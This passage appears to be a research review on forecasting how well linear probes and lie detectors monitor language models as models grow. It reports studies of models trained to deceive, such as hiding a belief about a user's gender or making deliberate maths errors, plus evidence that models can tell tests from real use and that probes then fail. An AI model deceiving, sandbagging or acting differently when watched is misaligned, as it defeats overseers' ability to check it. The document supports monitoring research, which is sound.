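Each dataset has up to a million training examples and 36,000 test examples. In the truth dataset, some kinds of fact appear only in the test examples, so a probe can't succeed just by learning what true statements about a topic such as birthplaces look like.

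The researchers compared two types of probe. The last-token probe is a linear classifier on one layer's activations at the final token. The all-layer probe uses activations from every layer to score every token, and its highest smoothed score determines the classification. On Qwen2.5 7B, the first has 3,584 weights and the second has 100,352. They trained both types on 20 base models (models not trained as chat assistants) from five families: Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, Ministral 3 and OLMo 3. For each model, they used ten training set sizes between 32 and a million labels.

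The models read these texts but did not write them. Even the sycophancy probe therefore detects a false claim in a conversation that someone else wrote, rather than a model's own decision to flatter a user.

### Error against model size

With a million labels, the all-layer probe's error on the truth dataset fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to 0.056 on the largest, with 72 billion. On log-log axes the seven models lie close to a straight line, so the size law is a power law, with N in billions of parameters:

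E(N) = A × N^−α

Wu and Wei estimated A = 0.15 and α = 0.22, with a standard error of 0.02 on α. A is the predicted error at 1 billion parameters. Each doubling of size multiplies the error by 2^−0.22, or 0.86. No model's error was more than 0.012 from the line.

The law can be extended to a model with 720 billion parameters, ten times the largest one measured:

E(720) = 0.15 × 720^−0.22 ≈ 0.035

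With A held fixed, raising α by one standard error gives 0.031 and lowering it gives 0.040. This range allows only for error in the slope and assumes that the straight line continues beyond 72 billion parameters, which no data confirm.

One reason the line might bend is that the law has no lower limit on error, while the test labels surely contain some mistakes. If 3% of them were wrong at random, even a perfect probe would have an error of 0.03. Wu and Wei also fitted formulas with a minimum error, and their best estimate of that minimum was zero on five of the six datasets and at most 0.002 on the sixth. But a minimum of 0.02 or 0.03 would be hard to notice on the truth dataset, where the lowest measured error was about twice that.

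### Error against the number of labels

A safety team rarely has a million labels, so it also needs to know how quickly a probe approaches E(N). With no labels, a probe can only guess, and its error is 0.5. The distance it can cover is therefore 0.5 − E(N), and the error at D labels is

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × (share of the distance still to cover)

Wu and Wei tried six formulas for this share and chose D₀ / (D + D₀). The constant D₀ is the number of labels at which the probe has covered half the distance. They fitted D₀ separately for each model and found that it fell roughly in proportion to N^−0.51, with a standard error of 0.15 on the exponent. They rounded this to a square root, D₀ = B/√N, so that one constant could replace seven. Substituting it gives the label law:

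E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

For Qwen2.5 on the truth dataset, B = 3,400. According to this law, a model four times as large needs half as many labels to cover the same share of the distance. The fit for individual models is rough:

| Qwen2.5 model | D₀ fitted to that model | D₀ from the law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 8,177 | 4,900 |
| 1.5B | 2,036 | 2,700 |
| 3B | 975 | 1,900 |
| 7B | 2,132 | 1,200 |
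| 14B | 846 | 880 |
| 32B | 1,356 | 590 |
| 72B | 243 | 400 |

For a model with 7 billion parameters and 10,000 labels, the size law gives an error floor of 0.15 × 7^−0.22 = 0.098. The remaining share of the distance to that floor is 3,400 / (3,400 + 10,000 × 2.65) = 0.114. The predicted error is therefore 0.098 + 0.402 × 0.114 = 0.144.

The measured error was higher, between 0.15 and 0.20. According to the law, about 8,600 labels should bring this model's error down to 0.15, but it took about 16,000. As with loss and compute, slightly underestimating the error can mean greatly underestimating the resources needed to reach a target.

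The last-token probe improves more gradually as labels are added, so its law needs one more constant to make the curve less steep. This constant would also have reduced the average gap between the all-layer probe's law and the measurements, from 0.040 to 0.012 on the general harm dataset and from 0.045 to 0.015 on the prompt injection dataset.

### Predictions for models outside the fit

To test the laws, Wu and Wei fitted them to a family's smallest models (three or more) and predicted the probe error for the next size up, which was usually two to three times as large. Only Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 had the minimum of four sizes this requires. With both types of probe and all six datasets, this gave 72 predictions at the largest number of labels.

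The size law's predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. Predictions from a straight line of error against the logarithm of size, drawn through the two largest models in the fit, were within 0.02 in 54% of cases. Fitting more model sizes made the predictions more accurate. On Qwen2.5, 7 of 12 predictions were within 0.02 when the researchers fitted three models, and 10 of 12 when they fitted six.

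The 72% figure applies only to probes with many labels. Over whole learning curves, from 32 labels to a million, 47% of predictions were within 0.02.

A tolerance of 0.02 is also generous when the probe's error is small, since it is more than a third of the 0.056 measured at 72 billion parameters. An appendix therefore reports relative errors and compares the law with a baseline that assumes no change from the largest model in the fit. For the next size up, the law's median relative error was 19%, against 26% for the baseline, a reduction of only about a quarter. The Delphi forecast of loss removed nearly all of the error of a no-change forecast, though over a much larger jump in compute.

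The law's advantage is clearer when the gap in model size is larger. In another appendix, Wu and Wei used the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, to predict the four larger ones.

| Test | Size or label law | No change |
|---|---|---|
| Next size up, within 25% of the measured error | 72% | 49% |
| 3B to 7B, within 0.02 | 64% | 64% |
| 3B to 32B and 72B, within 0.02 | 68% | 23% |
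| 3B to 32B and 72B, whole learning curves, within 0.02 | 39% | 9% |

The longest of these predictions covers a 24-fold increase in parameters, well beyond the next size. The third row has only 22 predictions, all from one family, and the 95% interval for the 45-percentage-point gap runs from 9 to 77. The Qwen2.5 predictions are also not fully independent of the larger models. Wu and Wei recorded each one before measuring the larger model, but they derived the form of both laws, including the square root, from all seven Qwen2.5 sizes.

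### Choosing a probe and a budget

Some decisions only require predicting which option is better, and that prediction can be right even when the predicted errors are slightly off. For example, the last-token probe does better with few labels, but the all-layer probe overtakes it as the number of labels grows. Using results from models with up to 14 billion parameters, Wu and Wei predicted that this would happen at 9,300 labels for Qwen2.5 32B on the truth dataset. The measured value was 9,100.

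The laws were less accurate about the size of the gap between the two probes. At a million labels, they predicted errors of 0.065 for the all-layer probe and 0.077 for the last-token probe, a difference of 0.012, but the measured difference was below 0.005.

In a random sample of 200 combinations of model and label count, using the laws to choose a probe gave the better probe, or one within 0.005 of it, 82% of the time. A fixed rule of using the all-layer probe above 10,000 labels did so 68% of the time.

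The researchers also tested whether the laws could predict which way of reaching a target error, collecting more labels or moving to a larger model, required the smaller product of parameters and labels. In 45 cases where one option's product was at least twice the other's, the laws correctly predicted the smaller one in 33, and a formula of the type that Hoffmann and colleagues used for loss did so in 17. That formula adds separate terms for size and data, so extra labels lower the predicted error by the same amount in every model. It therefore cannot represent larger models getting close to their error floor with fewer labels.

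### Differences between families and tasks

Error fell with size in every one of the 30 combinations of family and dataset, for both types of probe, but at very different rates. These are the constants for the all-layer probe on the truth dataset:

| Family | Models | Largest ÷ smallest | α | Error multiplied by, per doubling | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 12 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 404 |
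| Gemma 4 | 4 | 6.1 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 1,252 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 147 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 3,427 |
| OLMo 3 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 2,848 |
| Ministral 3 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 1,449 |

A forecast for one family is therefore of little use for another. At 9 billion parameters, the Qwen2.5 law gives an error of about 0.09, while the Qwen3.5 line gives 0.055. The choice of slope also affects the forecast at 720 billion parameters more than the standard error did. If the error starts at the 0.056 measured on Qwen2.5 72B, it would fall to 0.022 with Qwen3.5's slope and 0.044 with Ministral 3's.

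Some of the variation in slope may come from having too few models. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to just two neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes at a time, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, so in one pair the larger model had the higher error. With four neighbouring sizes, spanning a factor of about ten or more in size, α stayed between 0.17 and 0.25. The low slopes of Ministral 3 and OLMo 3 are within the range that fits to so few sizes produce, but the steep slopes of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 are outside it.

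Qwen2.5 7B has a higher error than the fitted line predicts. It also broke the trend in activation sparsity, perhaps because it has fewer layers than the 3-billion-parameter model. But the number of layers does not explain the size law as a whole. In three pairs of models with equal numbers of layers, the larger model had the lower error on every dataset, and the average drop in error matched the law's prediction from parameter count alone.

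How quickly the error falls with model size also depends on the task. On Qwen2.5, each doubling in size reduced the error by 25% for general harm and sycophancy, but by only 11% for policy violation. The policy violation labels come from a mix of human votes and AI judges and are probably noisier. On Gemma 4, doubling the model's size reduced the policy violation error by only about 3%.

### From base models to deployed ones

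Companies train models further before deploying them, which also changes probe error. Wu and Wei trained last-token probes on the chat versions of all seven Qwen2.5 models. With 100,000 labels, the errors were 0.60 to 0.87 times those for the base models. The laws fitted to base models overestimated the chat models' error in all 56 combinations of model and label count, by 0.084 on average. Laws fitted to the smaller chat models did much better. At 100,000 labels, all four of their predictions for the next size up were within 0.02 of the measured error, while assuming no change was that accurate in only two of the four cases. A team that plans to monitor a chat model should therefore fit the law to smaller chat models.

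A mixture-of-experts model has two sizes that could go into the law: its total number of parameters and the number it uses on each token. One Qwen3.5 model has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion on each token. Qwen3.5's line for the last-token probe predicts an error of 0.028 at 35 billion parameters and 0.089 at 3 billion. The measured error was 0.044, which the line predicts for an ordinary model of about 13 billion parameters. Only two mixture-of-experts models come from families with a fitted line, which is too few to give a reliable rule for converting them to an equivalent ordinary size.

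Error also falls during pretraining at a fixed model size. In OLMo 3 7B, it fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage, and then to 0.105 after a much shorter second stage. At the rate error falls with size in OLMo 3, a model would have to be about 3.5 times as large to match the second stage's improvement. A size law fitted to models with one training recipe could therefore be far off for a larger model trained with another, much as outlier dimensions depended on training choices.

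### In-context information that small models lack

A power law fitted to small models does not help forecast a property that those models do not represent at all. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, studied such a case in the Pythia family. They gave each model a list of six names, each paired with a one-word task, followed by some distracting text and a question about one of the names. They then used a linear probe on a middle layer to identify the right task from the activations at the end of the question. A probe that could detect which six tasks were on the list, but not which name each belonged to, would be right 17% of the time.

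In the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, the probe ended training at about this level or below. In the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, it was right 65% to 71% of the time. A trend fitted to the two smallest models would have missed the rise. A trend fitted to the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models would soon have predicted an accuracy above 100%, but accuracy changed little over the next sevenfold increase in size.

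No model between 410 million and 1 billion parameters was tested, so the rise could be a sudden step or a steep curve. The probe's accuracy after the rise also depends on the method. In a second version of the experiment, with separately written code and a layer chosen by a preliminary test, the probe was right 97% of the time on the 1.4-billion-parameter model. The plateau near 70% may therefore be partly due to using a fixed middle layer. Ravulapalli and Chadha also list results for OLMo 2, where the probe did better at 1 billion parameters (2.33 times the guessing level) than at 13 billion (1.58 times). Their release omits the code for these results, so nobody can check how they chose the layer.

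For a concept that appears only in much larger models, probes on every small model would have an error near 0.5, and the fitted slope would be close to zero. Forecasts of GSM8K scores from the small Delphi models failed for the same reason. Wu and Wei's six tasks avoided this problem because probes on even their smallest models, at about half a billion parameters, already performed well above chance.

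Ravulapalli and Chadha also trained a probe on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model and applied it unchanged as the model went through reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The probe's accuracy fell from 86% to 71%, while the accuracy of probes retrained at each stage fell only to 79%. Forecasts of probe error are for newly trained probes, so they would be too optimistic for a team that keeps using its old probe after a model update.

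### Probes for a model's own lies

Detecting deception is harder to study than detecting harmful text, because the label depends on what the model believes as well as on what it writes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. It used trivia questions that each model could answer correctly, and system prompts that led the model to answer honestly or to lie.

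Two of the four detectors were linear or other small probes trained separately for each model. The Apollo probe, named after the research group that developed it, reads the activations over the model's answer. The did-you-lie probe reads the activations at the model's yes or no when it is asked afterwards whether it lied. The third detector uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions, and the fourth is another AI model that reads the first model's written reasoning. Each detector was scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5.

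All four detectors tended to do better on models with higher scores on an index of capability benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. A small model can score higher on this index than a much larger one. For example, Qwen3.5 4B scores 27 and Llama 3.3 70B scores 14.

Cooney and colleagues' results for individual models show how little such a correlation helps in forecasting the next one:

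| Model | Apollo probe | Did-you-lie probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B (mixture of experts) | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.95 | 0.68 |

A power law fitted to the Apollo probe's error on the three smaller Qwen3 models predicted a balanced accuracy of about 0.93 at 32 billion parameters. The measured value was 0.74, the same as at 8 billion. On Gemma 4, the Apollo probe improved steadily with size, but the did-you-lie probe did worst on the largest model. These scores depend on a fixed threshold, so they may be noisier than AUROC, but a working monitor also needs a threshold.

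The more serious problem appeared when the researchers trained models to deceive instead of prompting them to. They made 13 such models from Qwen3.5 27B and Qwen3.6 27B. One type adapted its answers to a belief that the user was female, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Another deliberately made mathematical mistakes when the question was in English. To check that a model held the hidden belief, the researchers kept only answers where its written reasoning showed that belief.

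| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained deception | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The AI judge still scored 0.82, but the selection of answers favoured it because every hidden belief was visible in the reasoning it read.

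The Apollo probe's error rose from 0.09 to 0.25, almost threefold. On Wu and Wei's truth dataset, error changed by a similar factor over the whole range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A change in how a model comes to deceive can therefore affect probe error as much as a very large change in size, and a law fitted to prompted lies would not predict that effect.

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was close to guessing, but its AUROC of 0.75 shows that it could still partly rank lies above honest answers. Its accuracy was low because the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary answers, did not suit the new models. A good forecast of AUROC would not have revealed this problem. Wu and Wei also fit their laws to the share of harmful examples missed at a false-alarm rate of 1%, about as closely as they fit AUROC, but they did not report predictions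 for larger models on that measure.

Training caused only part of the drop. On a model that was merely prompted to keep the user's gender secret, the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was already at chance and its AUROC was only 0.68, so it detects this kind of lie poorly even without the training. The did-you-lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training caused most of its decline. All 13 deceptive models had 27 billion parameters, so the experiment does not show how the drop varies with model size.

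Better probes might recover some of the loss. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested larger probes, including a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens together, and reports that probes can detect sabotage and deception that a model does not put into words. But in Wu and Wei's experiments, adding a hidden layer to the last-token probe made almost no difference, so any gain may come from reading more layers and tokens. A better probe would not solve another problem that Cooney and colleagues point to, which is that a model might lie more detectably when it recognises a test than it would in real use.

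## The disputed power law for evaluation awareness

Tests of a model's honesty or safety are less informative if the model can tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. The studies discussed here measure how well a model's activations separate test prompts from prompts sent by real users (deployment prompts), which is narrower than evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

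In September 2025, a team led by Maheep Chaudhary claimed that this separation grows with model size as a power law, which would let researchers forecast it in larger models. Later measurements at more sizes do not support a general law.

### From 203 questions to one score

The method comes from Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, who used it on Llama 3.3 70B. It has four steps:

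1. Take 203 synthetic questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each with the options yes and no, labelled A and B. Run each question through the model twice, once with each answer filled in.
2. At every layer, average the activations at the answer token over the "yes" runs and subtract the average over the "no" runs. Scaled to a length of 1, the difference is that layer's direction.
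3. Run 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half from tests and half from deployment. Measure how far each token's activation extends along the direction, and average this over the prompt.
4. Calculate the AUROC of these averages at each layer and keep the best layer's value.

In Llama 3.3 70B, layer 23 had the highest AUROC of the 80 layers, at 0.816. A random direction at the same layer scored 0.517 and prompt length alone scored 0.584, so the tested direction picks up some difference between the two kinds of prompt. The 0.816 is somewhat inflated because the same 400 prompts were used to choose the layer and to calculate its AUROC.

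### A trend line without an exponent

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied this method to what they describe as 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Their evidence for a power law is a graph with a smoothed trend line. They don't give an exponent, a measure of fit or a prediction for a model left out of the fit, so nobody could calculate a forecast from the result.

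The paper names only ten models in its main analysis: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and one GPT-OSS model. Gemma 3 is therefore the only family with enough sizes to show the shape of a curve, and its 27-billion-parameter model departed from the family's pattern.

Chaudhary and colleagues left out Qwen2.5 because of unusual patterns across its layers and earlier reports that Qwen models had been trained on some benchmarks. Their appendix shows that Qwen's scores did not rise with model size, so leaving it out makes the trend look more general than it is.

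The graph plots the distance between AUROC and 0.5. An AUROC of 0.22 therefore counts as much as one of 0.78, even though at 0.22 the direction ranks most pairs of prompts in the wrong order.

### Six sizes of Qwen2.5

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) used the same method on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen2.5. In the table, a depth of 0 is the start of the network and 1 is the end. The last column gives the models' accuracy when Manek asked them directly whether each SAD prompt came from a test or from deployment. Guessing would give 50%.

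| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |
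| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 52% |

The smallest Llama model has the highest AUROC of all, and the largest Gemma model has the lowest.

Someone who had measured only the small Qwen models would have made a poor forecast. A straight line of AUROC against the logarithm of size, drawn through the models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, gives this value at 7 billion:

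0.792 + (0.792 − 0.711) × ln(7/3) / ln(3/0.5) ≈ 0.83

The measured value was 0.690. The forecast was off by 0.14, while assuming no change from the 3-billion-parameter model would have been off by 0.10. With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.05, so the choice of prompts probably does not explain the drop.

Wu and Wei's truth probes also did worse than expected on Qwen2.5 7B, but with enough labels their error followed a regular trend across the Qwen2.5 family. This suggests that the irregular results for evaluation awareness come from the concept or the method rather than from the family.

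Manek also checked whether the models had memorised SAD. Given the first 60% of a question, none of them produced a continuation close to the original, and Qwen2.5 did no better than the other families. The models' training data may still have included general material about AI evaluations, but memorisation of this dataset probably doesn't justify excluding Qwen.

### The shift from late layers to early ones

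Manek's main finding is that the best layer moves from the end of the network towards the start as models grow. In Qwen2.5, it is near the end at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and near the start at 14 and 32 billion. It is also earlier in Gemma 2 27B than in the smaller Gemma 2 models. Chaudhary and colleagues had also found an early best layer in the models they treated as anomalies, at layer 2 in Qwen2.5 32B and layer 3 in Gemma 3 27B.

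Manek cautiously suggests that small models recognise tests from local cues that become readable only after much processing, while large models represent the overall context from early on. The result for the 14-billion-parameter model does not fit this explanation well. The model has 48 layers, so a depth of 0.021 corresponds to the input to the first layer. At that point each activation is the stored vector for its token, and no information has passed between positions. An average of these vectors can reflect which tokens a prompt contains, but not their order or context. The AUROC of 0.754 therefore probably measures differences in vocabulary between the two sets of prompts.

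The direction at this layer is also probably unrelated to evaluation. The stored vector for the answer "A" is the same whether A means yes or no, so subtracting the averages can only give a difference between the two letters.

### Readable in the model, absent from its answers

The last column of Manek's table shows that a high AUROC does not mean that a model will recognise tests when asked. The Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters had the best probe scores in their family, but their answers were about as accurate as guessing. Llama 3.2 1B did no better, and only 60% of its answers were in a usable form.

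Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found the same disagreement in a larger set of models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They asked 37 models to classify conversations as tests or deployment and compared the results with probe scores. The rank correlation was −0.11, which is not significantly different from zero. The AUROC of the models' own classifications rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters, and instruction tuning raised it by 0.05 to 0.17.

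Evidence that models use the direction is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama 3.3 70B to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, then added the direction to its activations. This recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, compared with 83% when they told the model in the prompt that it was in deployment. Nayan and colleagues added a similar direction at three layers of Llama 3.1 8B at once. This changed how often the model complied with harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while random directions had no such effect.

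### Repeating the measurements

Nayan and colleagues also applied Nguyen and colleagues' probe method to about 35 models, some of which Manek had tested. For Llama 3.2, their results agree closely with Manek's, with the same best layers and AUROCs within about 0.01. The results differ for Gemma 2 9B, where Manek found a best AUROC of 0.660 near the end of the network, while Nayan and colleagues found 0.707 in the chat version and 0.755 in the base version, both at layer 4. In their data, Gemma 2 improves slightly from 2 to 9 billion parameters instead of getting worse.

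The chat versions of Gemma 3 provide the strongest evidence for a rising trend. Nayan and colleagues found scores of 0.680, 0.755 and 0.810 at 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) reports 0.61, 0.75 and 0.79 for the same sizes. But the base versions of Gemma 3 scored 0.761, 0.773 and 0.696, and Qwen3's scores did not rise between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters.

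As with Qwen2.5, the forecasts in the table use a simple method: draw a line through two smaller models and extend it to a larger one.

| Measurements | Models in the fit | Target | Forecast | Measured | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manek, Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 3B | 7B | 0.830 | 0.690 | 0.792 |
| Manek, Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B | 27B | 0.590 | 0.586 | 0.660 |
| Nayan and colleagues, Gemma 3 chat | 1B, 4B | 12B | 0.815 | 0.810 | 0.755 |
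| Singh and Chaudhary, Gemma 3 chat | 1B, 4B | 12B | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Two of the forecasts are very accurate, but one line slopes down and the other slopes up, so they do not support a common law. The last two rows cover the same three models and differ mainly in the smallest model's score, which is 0.68 in one row and 0.61 in the other. That difference is enough to turn an excellent forecast into one that is worse than assuming no change.

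### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between model families, which have different training data and instruction tuning. Heidari and colleagues compared successive training stages of OLMo 3 and found that probes separated the two kinds of prompt better after the first stage of instruction tuning. But family differences cannot explain why two teams get different results for Gemma 2 9B, or why scores change when the parameters stay the same. Nayan and colleagues found that turning written reasoning on or off in Qwen3 models changed the best AUROC by up to 0.05 and, in the 8-billion-parameter model, moved the best layer from 20 to 4.

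Keeping only the best layer adds to this instability. In Singh and Chaudhary's results for Gemma 3 12B, AUROC is 0.79 at layer 16 and 0.46 at layer 17. Because layers add to the residual stream, a distinction readable at one layer should usually still be readable at the next. One possible cause of the drop is Gemma 3's massive activations, which can dominate an average over tokens. Larger models also tend to have more layers, so they have more chances of a high score. Random directions score close to 0.5, so choosing the best layer cannot by itself produce an AUROC of 0.8, but it could distort a comparison between scores of 0.75 and 0.80.

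The small number of training items is another weakness. Wu and Wei's label law suggests that training on only 203 questions would blur the differences between model sizes, though they derived the law for a different type of probe.

The method also takes its direction from a single answer token after a question about being in a test, but its score is an average over every token of an ordinary prompt. The direction's sign may not carry over between these two kinds of text. Singh and Chaudhary's direction for Phi-3 Medium worked best in reverse, with an AUROC of 0.22 at three layers (0.78 when reversed), compared with 0.73 at its best layer without reversal. Someone using the direction as a monitor would need labelled prompts to know whether to reverse it.

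### Recognising a test or recognising its format

A probe might also respond to a prompt's format. Test prompts are often multiple-choice questions or short exercises, while users write more loosely. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated the effects of format and context in Llama 3.1 8B using four sets of prompts: benchmark questions, ordinary user requests, user requests rewritten as benchmark questions, and conversational prompts from a dialogue test.

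A probe trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary requests classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, and none of the conversational test prompts. When Devbunova trained a probe on all four sets, it classified 7.2% of the rewritten requests and all of the conversational test prompts as tests. This suggests that the activations contain information about more than format. However, the second probe was trained and scored on prompts from the same four sources, so it may have learned to recognise each source separately.

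Format can affect the score of Nguyen and colleagues' direction on SAD, even though the direction does not come from a comparison between benchmarks and chat. Nayan and colleagues therefore tested it on Devbunova's prompts. The three Gemma 3 chat models scored 0.745, 0.673 and 0.728, in order of size. The steady rise they had shown on SAD disappeared, so it may have been a trend in how the models represent format.

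The score might even measure different things at different model sizes. Singh and Chaudhary asked models to explain why a prompt looked like a test or a real request, and another model sorted the explanations. Gemma 3 1B and 4B relied on formatting or artificial-looking details in at least 94% of cases. Gemma 3 12B did so in 66%, and in another 33% it recognised a known benchmark or reasoned about the purpose of the prompt. If these explanations match what happens inside the models, which they may not, a curve through all three sizes would combine two different abilities.

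### Newer models and a decisive experiment

Heidari and colleagues tested six models, including Gemma 4 31B and two sizes each of Qwen3 and OLMo 3. They built the direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described the other party as a real user or an evaluator, and tested it on real user messages and prompts from an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, the direction's AUROC was above 0.7 in every model, while random directions stayed near 0.5. These results extend the basic finding to newer models, but two sizes per family are too few to test a power law.

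A decisive experiment would use models of at least six sizes from one family, all with the same training recipe and instruction tuning. Researchers would train the probes on thousands of prompts in which format and context vary independently, then test them on prompts from new sources. They would use a separate set of prompts to choose the layer and the sign, and repeat the measurement with several prompt templates. They would then fit the trend without the largest model, publish a forecast for that model, and compare the forecast's error with the error from assuming no change.

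If the forecast succeeded on SAD but failed on the format-controlled prompts, the law would track prompt format rather than evaluation awareness. If it succeeded on both, it would predict how readable the distinction between evaluation and deployment is in a larger model. Using it as a warning would also require evidence that the model acts on that distinction.

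## Linear concept directions across model sizes

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that features are directions in activation space. If true, it would explain why linear probes work so often. A forecaster would also want to know whether models represent concepts more linearly as they grow, and whether a direction found in a small model also works in a large one.

### Versions of the hypothesis

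Researchers use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for several claims, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes it as a family of hypotheses. The strong version is that every feature a network uses is a direction, and the weak version is that some features are. Finding a feature that is not a direction would therefore refute only the strong version.

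*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* proposes testing one claim at a time, each specifying a model, a layer, a feature, a dataset and an error tolerance. The feature counts as linearly represented if some linear function of the layer's activations predicts it with an average error within the tolerance. Under this definition, a result for a 7-billion-parameter model does not establish whether a 70-billion-parameter model represents the same feature linearly.

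A linear probe's accuracy can depend on how the feature is defined. The survey describes linear probes on a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. The probes identified whether a piece was black or white with only 62% to 75% accuracy, which might suggest a nonlinear representation. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers instead used probes to identify whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

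### Place and time in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) did an early test across model sizes in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They ran tens of thousands of names through the three sizes of Llama 2 and trained linear probes on the activations to predict each place's latitude and longitude, or the date of each person, artwork or headline. They scored the probes with R², where 1 is perfect. They also trained a nonlinear probe, a small neural network, on the same activations.

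The forecasts in the table come from a power law fitted to the unexplained share, 1 − R², of the two smaller models.

| Names | 7B | 13B | 70B | Forecast for 70B | Nonlinear probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.928 | 0.926 |
| Places in the US | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.880 | 0.869 |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.284 | 0.312 |
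| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.848 | 0.839 |
| Books, songs and films | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.848 | 0.884 |
| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.797 | 0.739 |

The linear probes improved with size on every dataset because the larger models contained more accurate information, not because the concepts became more linear. The nonlinear probe did not beat the linear one by more than 0.02 at any size, so the information was already about as linear as it could be at 7 billion parameters.

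The forecasts are fairly good. Their average error is 0.035, compared with 0.065 for a forecast of no change from the 13-billion-parameter model, and they are more accurate on five of the six datasets. However, two models are too few to show whether a power law is the right curve. The trend would also not apply to Pythia, where the probes did much worse. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama 2 on 2 trillion.

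A probe can predict latitude well even if the model has no latitude direction. The model might have a separate feature for each country, and the probe could add these up, weighting each by the country's latitude. To check, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country and tested them on that country. On an error score where guessing gives 0.5, the average error in the 70-billion-parameter model rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes usually put the missing country in roughly the right direction from the others but not in the right place. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.170, so a tenfold increase in size made almost no difference.

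### Truth

There is better evidence that size changes how models represent truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave the same three Llama 2 models simple statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and looked at the directions along which the activations varied most.

In the smallest model, statements comparing two numbers clustered by superficial details, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion-parameter model, true statements of both types separated from false ones along a common direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract concepts, possibly including truth.

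They also tested whether the models use these directions. Each direction ran from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. They added or subtracted it from the activations while the model judged whether a Spanish word had been translated correctly. A score of 0 means this had no effect, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse.

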